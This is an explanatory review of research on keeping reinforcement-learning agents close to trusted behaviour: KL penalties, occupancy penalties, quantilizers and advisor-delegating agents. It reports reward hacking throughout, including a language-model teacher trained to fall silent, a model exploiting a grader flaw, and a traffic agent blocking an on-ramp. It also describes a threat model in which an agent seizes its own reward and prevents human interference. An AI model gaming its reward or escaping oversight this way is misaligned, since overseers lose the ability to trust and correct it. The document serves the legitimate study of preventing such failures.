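An event that trusted people cause once in a million episodes can therefore happen in 76% of the agent's episodes on a budget of 10 nats. On a budget of 20, it can happen in every episode, because making it certain takes only 13.8 nats. To keep the event below 1%, the budget for the entire episode would have to be about 0.08 nats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that staying close to the base policy guarantees that reward hacking stays rare only if the base policy seldom hacks and the KL limit is small.

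These are worst cases, which the agent reaches only if its reward makes the event worth using the whole budget. But the penalty limits only how much the agent's behaviour changes, so it does not steer the agent towards using the budget for something better.

The bottom row of the table shows the main strength of the KL divergence, but a language model offers this protection only in principle, because its token probabilities are rarely zero. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, whole texts can still be astronomically unlikely. If an agent had to write one particular text of 200 tokens, and the base policy gave each token a one in ten chance, the KL divergence would be 460 nats. A KL budget can therefore exclude a long, intricate departure from the base policy, but it allows a simple pattern such as silence because the base model soon assigns that pattern a high probability.

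### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Engineers normally have to use an imitation of the trusted policy as the base. Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show why this weakens the guarantee. The trusted policy always chooses tails, but the imitation chooses heads with probability 0.005. An agent that copies the imitation exactly will therefore sometimes choose heads, which the trusted policy never does.

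- KL(trusted, base) is about 0.005 nats, so by the measure that behaviour cloning minimises, the imitation is excellent.
- KL(agent, base) is zero, so the agent satisfies any budget.
- KL(agent, trusted) is infinite, because the agent sometimes chooses heads and the trusted policy never does.

The paper's Proposition 1 is the general result that the third divergence can be infinite, however small the first two are. The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two towns close to the same village are also close to each other.

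Cohen and colleagues believe that the silent teacher is an example. If an agent with a budget of 10 nats falls silent in every chat, the base model must give such chats a probability of at least 1 in e¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. They doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." They therefore infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced Mixtral's training data, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

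They did not check this guess about the training data. Web text may well include scripts and forms in which a speaker's name precedes a blank line. If so, Mixtral may have accurately reproduced a quirk of its data, and the mistake would be trusting everything in the data. The agent could exploit either flaw in the same way.

### Why an open-minded imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour

The theoretical part of the argument concerns a *Bayesian imitator*, which starts with many weighted hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. After every observed action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

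Cohen and colleagues use the broadest version, *Solomonoff induction*, whose hypotheses include every behaviour that a computer program could generate. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple behaviours, which short programs can generate, start with more weight.

Suppose the imitator has years of recordings of a nurse handing over cups, and no fire alarm went off in any of them. The hypothesis that the nurse is always careful fits these recordings exactly as well as the absurd hypothesis that the nurse is careful until the first fire alarm and throws every cup from then on. More recordings without an alarm can't change the ratio of the two hypotheses' weights. If the absurd one takes 20 more bits to write down, its weight stays at about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the other's.

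Then an alarm sounds for the first time. If the first hypothesis has nearly all the weight, the imitator now assigns a probability of about one in a million to the nurse throwing every cup from here on. An agent held near this imitator can also throw every cup, using at most about 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats, of its KL budget.

That amount of KL divergence is enough for any number of cups. Each throw is evidence for the absurd hypothesis, so the imitator becomes more confident that the next cup will be thrown too. If it had treated each throw as an independent accident with a chance of one in a hundred, ten throws would have used 46 nats. The silent teacher's KL divergence also rose sharply at the start and very little afterwards.

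Theorem 1 replaces cup-throwing with the pursuit of reward. Take any program that imitates the demonstrator. A slightly longer program does the same until some event E happens for the first time, and then carries out a plan that earns nearly the maximum possible reward. The extra length, in bits, is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d.

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. K(v) is the length of a description of v, the number that determines when the search for a plan stops. The constant d covers the code for the search and a few if-statements.

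The longer program made the same predictions as the shorter one until E happened, so the data cannot have lowered its relative weight. Adding up over all such pairs, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight lies on programs that switch to the reward-seeking plan. The agent can therefore follow that plan for less than Δ · ln 2 nats. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser limit.)

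Δ does not depend on how carefully the demonstrators behaved or on the number of recordings. The agent can also imitate the base policy, which uses none of its KL budget, until an unprecedented event occurs, and then use the budget.

The harm in this scenario also depends on the researchers' assumption, taken from earlier work, that earning nearly the maximum reward is dangerous. They imagine an agent that could secure the maximum permanently only by seizing control of its own reward and preventing people from interfering. Theorem 1 would be good news if the reward perfectly captured what the designers want.

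### Why more data and other distances do not help

More recordings should help a little. As the imitator's experience grows, the simplest events have already happened, so any event still to come takes more bits to describe. This increases K(E), and with it the amount of KL budget the switch uses. But this protection grows very slowly. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

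The proof uses events such as "the clock has reached step T". Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a thousand, have very short descriptions, so however long the agent has run, there is always a future step with a short description.

This milestone may come long after anyone has switched the agent off, so the proposition is less informative about an agent that runs for a million steps than about one that runs forever. Cohen and colleagues support the practical point with an analogy to self-driving cars, which still meet road conditions that are missing from their developers' huge datasets.

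Limiting *total variation distance* instead of KL divergence gives a worse result. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.1, a robot could throw the cup 10% of the time even if no person has ever thrown one. By Theorem 2, an agent that maximises reward under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward, even if the base policy is the trusted policy itself.

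### How far the argument reaches

Twenty nats is about 29 bits, or fewer than four characters of ordinary text. The code for a search over plans would be unlikely to fit in that space, so Theorem 1 does not show that a 20-nat budget allows an agent to maximise its reward. The theorem is more relevant to agents that run for a long time. An allowance of 0.04 nats per token over a million tokens adds up to 40,000 nats, enough for a program of about seven kilobytes. However, Theorem 1 gives only an upper limit on the number of nats the switch requires, and the true number may be much lower.

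Solomonoff induction also cannot be computed, so no real model performs it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and that a failure in this case should make developers wary as their models become more careful and open-minded. Mixtral does not explicitly weigh hypotheses, but its training minimises KL(data, model), which is also the right objective for a Bayesian imitator.

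The experiment supports some of the argument's premises. Mixtral gave a small but usable probability to behaviour that teachers seldom show, reward training amplified it, and the behaviour was simple. The researchers say they did not confirm another premise, that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple for a different reason. They also did not introduce an unprecedented event partway through a chat to see whether an agent would save its KL budget for that event.

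The evidence is also narrow, coming from six agents, two budgets and one simulated student, with a language model as the judge. The harm was mild, since the teacher's worst behaviour would probably seem condescending to a student. Budgets of 10 and 20 nats are permissive even with a perfect base policy, so the experiment does not show how much of the silence came from imperfect imitation and how much from the size of the budget.

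### Replies and later evidence

The 2025 conference version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, still states that all cutting-edge language models are held near a predictive base policy. That is no longer general practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent language model projects, such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave out the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, since it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing it. Dropping the penalty avoids the false comfort that Cohen and colleagues warn about, but it also removes that limit on the damage.

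In newer experiments on a coding task, described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a KL penalty exploited a flaw in the grader in up to 49.8% of attempts. Raising the penalty's weight suppressed this, but mostly by preventing useful learning. The penalised model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty happened to reduce reward hacking and reached 97.8% accuracy. A strong penalty cancelled the reduction and lowered accuracy to 82.1%. The penalty keeps a model close to the base model's mixture of honest solutions and hacks, so it helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

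Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a separate argument in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that KL penalties can fail even when the base policy is perfect. They consider rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still common enough to matter. Suppose most answers earn a reward of about 1, and a useless answer with a chance of one in a million under the base policy earns 1,000 by mistake. Raising its chance to 5% adds about 50 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.5 nats from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this failure may not affect those models. The silent teacher shows that a penalty can also fail when rewards are between 0 and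 1.

In a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader of the paper objected that avoiding everything the demonstrator might not do works only until somebody wants the AI to do a task the demonstrator couldn't. Another argued that people can judge results far beyond what they could achieve themselves, and would gladly reward a cure for malaria, for instance, even if it involved some steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this, describing their approach as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best performance possible.

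A third commenter compared the silent teacher to an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested checking that a chat looks normal in summary as well as token by token. Many transcripts can share one summary, so the agent's divergence from the base model can't be larger for summaries than for transcripts. If transcripts are already limited to 20 nats, a second 20-nat limit on summaries would add nothing. A much tighter limit on summaries could help. For example, if the base model falls silent in 1 of 22,000 chats, a limit of 0.1 nats on a summary that records only whether the teacher falls silent would hold the agent's rate of silence to about 2%.

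Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. A follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), uses an agent's open-mindedness about unprecedented events to make it cautious. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a loss as large as −L. When something simple happens for the first time, the agent cannot rule out that this loss will follow, so its forecast of future reward drops and a trusted mentor takes over.

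Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never triggers an event E before a mentor does, provided that L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant. Each additional bit in the event's description therefore doubles the loss that the agent must believe possible. The agent also avoids new events that are harmless or useful, such as a result that none of its mentors could achieve. Like Solomonoff induction, the agent cannot be computed, and nobody has tested an approximation.

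### Clones that are too confident away from the data

The argument assumes an imitator that becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations. Cloned neural networks in robotics can become more certain instead. Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied clones that output an average action and a spread around it in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). One clone learned to open a door with a simulated five-fingered hand from 25 demonstrations. Its spread was small along the demonstrated paths and fell almost to zero away from them, where it should have been large. Training fits the network only to the demonstrated situations, so nothing keeps the spread wide elsewhere.

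This makes a KL penalty too strict in states where the clone's average action is a poor guess, because those are the states where the agent has to copy that action most closely. When the agent's actions and the clone's have the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their average actions, divided by 2σ². For a difference of 0.5, that is 12.5 nats if σ is 0.1, and 1,250 nats if σ is 0.01.

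Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose spread grows with distance from the data. On the door task, the agent then reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, a quarter of what the previous best method needed. In another test, they kept the average actions the same and changed only the spread. Agents succeeded in nearly all attempts with the Gaussian process's spread, and in at most 20% with spreads from neural networks. Neither setting a minimum spread nor combining several networks solved the problem.

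Rudner and colleagues want a wide spread in unfamiliar states because it lets the agent explore and find better actions. Cohen and colleagues consider the same freedom dangerous because it lets the proxy reward determine what the agent does. Which description fits a large language model probably depends on the situation. In the silent chats, Mixtral behaved more like the open-minded imitator, since it accepted a strange new pattern after a few turns.

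The KL penalty would not protect a toddler who is sitting in the chair when the robot arm hands over its cup, whichever imitator is the base policy. With an overconfident clone, the penalty would hold the arm to its usual reach, while with an open-minded imitator, the arm could do whatever earned the most reward and incur little extra penalty. Neither choice adds a penalty for entering a state that nobody demonstrated.

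## Penalising unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions

Suppose a delivery robot acts for 1,000 steps. At the first step it goes through a side door, which the base policy does 1% of the time. This adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to its KL divergence from the base policy. It then spends the other 999 steps copying the base policy in a wing of the building where the base policy seldom goes, and those steps add nothing. A second robot stays in the usual corridors but sounds its warning beep slightly louder than usual at every step. If the base policy's loudness varies with a standard deviation of σ, a shift of 0.096σ at each step also adds up to about 4.6 nats. Both robots use the same amount of a KL budget, although only the first has entered unfamiliar states.

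The occupancy measure separates them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the difference between the agent's occupancy measure, μ_agent, and the base policy's, μ_base. They measure it with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = average of [ μ_agent(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) − 1 ],

taken over the agent's own steps. The first robot spends nearly all its time in a wing where the base policy spends about 1% of its time, so the ratio is about 100 and χ² is about 99. For the second robot, χ² is about 0.009. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures also separates the robots, at 4.6 and 0.0046 nats, but it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself, so it penalises very unfamiliar states much more heavily.

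### A correlation that optimisation breaks

The argument for this penalty starts from a definition of reward hacking. Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore call a reward function an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

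One example is a simulated motorway with an on-ramp, where a learning agent controls a few of the cars. The designers want short commutes and reward average speed, which is correlated with shorter commutes under a standard model of human driving. But an agent trained on speed alone parked a car on the on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose, while the cars stuck on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop there for good, so the correlation did not cover that situation.

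The definition lets the two rewards disagree by any amount in states that the base policy rarely visits. An earlier definition counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, and almost no real proxy meets that condition. The new definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9. But if the base policy comes from clumsy demonstrators, an agent that exploits a flaw and still does slightly better than they do is not hacking under this definition.

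### What the penalty guarantees

The paper's main theorem limits how far the true reward can fall:

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

Each gain is the agent's average reward per step minus the base policy's, with later steps discounted. Each σ is the standard deviation of that reward over the base policy's steps. The theorem assumes that the proxy is r-correlated with the true reward under this base policy. It also assumes that the agent enters only states that the base policy sometimes enters, and takes only actions that the base policy sometimes takes in those states.

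The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. With the rewards scaled to unit variance, the remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. When the agent changes how often it visits each state, the remainder's average can change by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any rise in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

If r is 0.8, the robot in the unfamiliar wing needs a proxy gain of about six standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain. The robot with the louder beep needs about 0.06 standard deviations. A proxy gain cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations, which limits the true gain the theorem can guarantee. At a χ² of 1, the theorem can guarantee at most half a standard deviation of true reward when r is 0.8, and 0.15 when r is 0.3.

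An agent that copies the base policy scores zero on the right-hand side, so an agent that maximises the right-hand side scores at least zero and cannot do worse than the base policy on average. It may not do any better, however. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy would improve both rewards while keeping to familiar states and actions, yet the bound never rises above zero.

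They also prove that penalising the average divergence between action distributions cannot give this kind of guarantee, for any of a broad family of divergences. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one, with no way back. With a horizon of about 100 steps, that chance is 1%. An agent that doubles it to 2% diverges from the base policy by only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but the good state's share of the time spent in the two states falls from a half to a third. A longer horizon makes the divergence per step as small as one likes, while the good state's share falls by the same amount. The total divergence, however, stays near 0.13 nats for an agent that starts in the good state, which supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to count the total.

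### Estimating how unfamiliar a state is

Action probabilities can be read off a policy network, but an occupancy measure also depends on the environment and usually has no formula. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the agent's steps from the base policy's. If the agent takes some action in some state three times as often as the base policy does, the best guess on seeing that pair is a 75% chance that it came from the agent. The odds are three to one, which is the ratio the researchers need. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

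1. Run the agent and the base policy in the environment for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator's output, d(s, a), to be high on the agent's steps and low on the base policy's. With perfect training, e^d equals the ratio.
3. Average e^d − 1 over the agent's steps to estimate χ².
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1) from the proxy reward at each step, where λ is the penalty's weight, and update the agent with PPO.

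The estimate was accurate in the blood-glucose simulator, where the researchers compared it with the exact ratio. To keep training stable, they capped the penalty on any single step and left out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when averaging. Both measures weaken the penalty for rare, very unfamiliar states, where the theorem's penalty is largest.

This penalty covers only unfamiliar states that the agent brings about. If a toddler climbs into the chair regardless of what the robot arm does, the toddler appears equally often under the agent's policy and the base policy, so the ratio is 1 and there is no penalty. If no toddler appears during training, the discriminator has no examples of one to learn from, and the finished agent runs without the discriminator.

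### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy in five environments:

- **Traffic:** the motorway with the on-ramp. The base policy was a clone of the human-driver model.
- **Pandemic:** an agent sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The base policy was a clone of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used against COVID-19.
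- **Blood glucose:** an agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to health, while the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. The base policy was a clone of a standard controller.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot in a gridworld waters plants, and the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The base policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10% of the time.
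- **Language model:** a small reward model serves as the proxy for a much larger one, and the base policy is a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters.

The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with each penalty set to its best-performing weight.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
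| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the base policy every time. The advantage of penalising occupancy is clearest in blood glucose control. An agent can save money by giving slightly less insulin at each step. This barely changes its action distribution, but the reductions add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty applies to these unusual glucose levels.

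Agents trained directly on the true reward show how much improvement was possible. The occupancy χ² penalty achieved about 85% of that improvement in traffic and blood glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. Penalising unfamiliar states alone, with the KL divergence, raised the pandemic figure to 21%. Both pandemic figures may be low because the best lockdown policies are unlike anything the base policy does.

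These results also depend on choosing the weight well. In the traffic environment, the agent hacked the reward when occupancy χ² had a quarter of its best weight, and it scored −54.35 thousand. In the blood glucose environment, five times the best weight gave a score of −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy's. In theory a heavier penalty should hold the agent closer to the base policy, so the shortfall probably comes from imperfect training. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight by the true reward it produced, which a designer with only a proxy cannot see. The theorem's recommended weight is λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²), but r also depends on the true reward.

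*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that ORPO optimises against a single fixed proxy. The paper instead trains agents against the worst case among all r-correlated proxies, and reports better worst-case returns than ORPO in several environments. The designer still has to choose a value for r.

For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are identical. The model receives a prompt it did not choose and writes one reply, so it does not affect which states it meets. Even if each token is treated as a separate action, the two KL divergences are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Penalising occupancy with the KL divergence would therefore not have stopped Cohen and colleagues' teacher from falling silent. Using the chi-squared divergence instead might have helped, since a KL divergence of 10 nats implies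 a χ² of at least 22,000.

The χ² penalty was also more reliable in the language-model experiment. Across its five runs, another language model rated the trained model's answers above the base model's 52.0–54.0% of the time. With the KL penalty, the range was 11.9–53.8%, because the trained model hacked the reward in one run. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

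### When no weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether an occupancy penalty could, even in principle, identify good behaviour. They trained three policies in each of four gridworlds. The *frozen* policy learned in a safe version of the world, with no opportunity to hack, and then stopped learning. The *hacking* policy learned from the flawed reward in the full world, and the *oracle* learned from the true reward. They scored each policy by its flawed reward minus λ times its divergence from the frozen policy, and checked whether any positive λ gave the oracle the highest score.

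They repeated this with ten random seeds, using both KL and the square root of χ². When the policies chose actions with probabilities that rose smoothly with their estimated value, a suitable λ existed for every seed in Absent Supervisor and for none in the other three worlds. When the policies took the action with the highest estimated value, except for 5% random exploration, a suitable λ existed for 40–60% of seeds in Box Moving, 40–50% in Absent Supervisor, 0–30% in Tomato Watering and none in Rocks and Diamonds.

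Suppose, for example, that the frozen policy earns 10, the oracle earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a divergence of 3. The oracle beats the frozen policy only if λ is below 2 and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 16, so no λ works. If the hacking policy's divergence were 20 instead of 3, any λ between 0.9 and 2 would work. When the hacking policy earns more of the flawed reward than the other two, a suitable λ exists only if the oracle's gain in that reward over the frozen policy, per unit of divergence, is larger than the hacking policy's.

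The penalty is not guaranteed to block a new way to cheat while allowing a good new method. The score depends only on a policy's flawed reward and its distance from the base policy. If the cheat and the good method are equally far from the base policy, and the cheat gets more of the flawed reward, it scores higher whatever the weight on the penalty. A large enough weight rules out both, and the agent goes back to doing what the base policy does.

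This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the base policy. The new test compared three fixed policies and did not train any agent with the penalty, so another policy might still achieve a partial improvement over the frozen one without hacking. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato world, ORPO clearly improved on the base policy. But much of the room for improvement there came from the 10% of the base policy's actions that were random, and an agent can drop those without visiting new states.

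Opryshko and colleagues' own method adds information about which new experiences are good to learn from. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the agent forecasts how its policy would develop with and without learning from it. The agent discards the experience if its current estimate of future reward is lower for the policy that learned from it. This performed about as well as the oracle in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. The method needs initial data free of hacking, and it can fail if the agent already values the flawed behaviour. In Tomato Watering, it worked only when the researchers supplied a world model that distinguished watered tomatoes from those that only looked watered.

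### Sampling from the best of the base policy

With a *quantilizer*, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The designer ranks the behaviours in a base distribution by proxy reward and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. The agent then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. When q is 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring behaviour that the base policy could produce.

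When a quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base policy's probability mass, it multiplies the probability of each remaining behaviour by at most 1/q. Expected harm is the sum of each behaviour's probability times its harm, so it also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. This bound holds even if the designer does not know which behaviours are harmful. With q = 0.01, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the quantilizer.

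A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a χ² of 99, the same as the robot at the side door. But the quantilizer limits how much the probability of each behaviour can increase, while a limit on either divergence constrains only an average over behaviours. An agent limited to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats over whole episodes could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to about 38%, and one limited to a χ² of 99 could raise it to about 1%.

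The bound is useful only if the base policy's expected harm is tiny. If one demonstrator in 100 tosses the cup, and tossing is the fastest way to hand it over, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks by speed may toss it every time. If the base policy is a clone, its mistakes can add to the expected harm. To show with 95% confidence that a clone causes a particular harm in fewer than one in a million episodes, engineers would need about three million test episodes in which that harm never occurs.

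The 1/q bound also covers only a single quantilized choice, so an agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely as it is under the demonstrated behaviour. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for this kind of reason. Ranking whole episodes avoids the problem, but the agent must then generate about 1/q candidate episodes for each one it carries out and have a way to predict their rewards.

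Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines another condition, that whatever the proxy leaves out can only do harm. If this omitted harm averages k across the demonstrators' behaviour, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. That guarantee disappears if the omitted effects can also bring unlimited benefits. For example, half of the demonstrated behaviours might do enormous harm and the other half equally enormous good, so that k is zero, and the ranking might select the harmful half. Only exact imitation then keeps a guarantee.

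Carey also built quantilizers from people's recorded play in three simple games, by cloning only the recordings with the highest proxy reward. The quantilizers all did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximise the proxy. Compared with cloning all the recordings, cloning the top 1% did substantially better in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forwards, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Small fractions leave little to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

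MIRI expects the base distribution to steer a quantilizer towards more predictable strategies as well as safer ones. The quantilizer only chooses behaviours that the base policy might produce. With q = 0.01, however, it chooses only from the 1% that score highest on the proxy, so an observer who expects typical human behaviour could be surprised every time.

If a clone does harm more often in situations outside its demonstrations, a quantilizer can multiply that higher rate by 1/q.

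## Agents that ask a person when unsure

Quantilizers and KL penalties both rely on a base policy that engineers finish building before the agent starts work. In situations that the recordings do not cover, the agent has only the clone's prediction of what the demonstrator would do. Other methods keep the demonstrator available while the agent works. The agent acts alone when it has good evidence about what the demonstrator might do, and otherwise hands over control so that a person does the risky exploring.

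### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls an irreversible mistake a *trap* and gives a minimal example with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, but taking action b even once moves the agent to a state where it earns nothing forever. In the second, a and b swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only find out by taking one of the actions, so no algorithm does well in both.

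Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning avoids this problem. Some assumes there are no traps, and some divides time into episodes that restart, so that a fatal mistake ruins only one episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for restarting episodes eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a simulator, but it makes them unacceptable for uses such as surgery.

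Exploration can be dangerous even when it is not careless. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, such an agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best still possible from its current position. This is a weak requirement. An agent stuck in a trap satisfies it, because nothing else it could do would be better.

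The researchers proved that, for such an agent, any event eventually either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world normally has that ability.

Suppose a robot has twice put its arm in a furnace and gained nothing. A program could simulate a world that matches everything the robot has observed, but in which the third attempt brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every such world therefore has to try again, and again after each failure. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

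The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world earns close to the maximum reward forever, but the result holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. The proof gives no timescale, so an agent might run for years before anything goes wrong. Still, the result means that designers who want safe exploration need a goal other than eventual optimality.

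Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent should aim to do at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero over time. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must be trusted not to cause the harm in question. In a small simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than its mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

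### Letting an advisor take the first step

Kosoy's delegative agent works in a world with a finite number of states and actions. In each round it either acts or delegates. If it delegates, an advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees both the choice and the result.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent then repeats these steps:

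1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current probabilities.
2. In each round, it finds the action that is best in the long run if this hypothesis is true.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take the action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise, it takes the action.
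4. It updates the probabilities using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

Suppose a machine has three buttons. One earns a point, one does nothing and one breaks the machine for good. There are six ways to assign these effects to the buttons, so the agent has six hypotheses. The advisor never presses the button that breaks the machine, and presses the other two equally often.

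Each button breaks the machine under two of the six hypotheses, so the agent starts by delegating. If the advisor presses the left button and earns a point, the agent can press that button from then on. If the left button does nothing, the agent still can't tell which of the others is dangerous, so it keeps delegating until the advisor presses a new one. The agent delegates twice on average and then earns a point every round, while the advisor would earn one every other round.

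The agent relies on the advisor never entering a trap, so a single press by the advisor proves that a button is safe. The lack of a press is much weaker evidence that a button is a trap, because the advisor may not have tried that button yet.

### The regret bound and its assumptions

*Regret* is the difference between the reward the agent can expect and the reward that the best possible policy would earn in the same environment. It includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. Kosoy scales it to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that, for a long enough planning horizon, it is at most

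C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1) ]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t measures the loss from mistakes the agent can recover from. The agent's planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, where γ is the discount factor. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold, so the agent delegates in a much smaller share of rounds. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound on regret.

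The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- One of the agent's hypotheses is true.
- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- In every state, the advisor takes a long-term optimal action with a probability greater than ε.
- The designer sets η and T to suit a horizon chosen in advance.

An agent that always delegated would be as safe as its advisor, but the theorem would not hold for it, because the advisor may rarely take the best action. If the advisor takes that action 2% of the time, the trained agent may take it every time. As with the robots in *Behavioral Exploration*, the agent is limited to actions the advisor might take, but it need not take them at the same rate.

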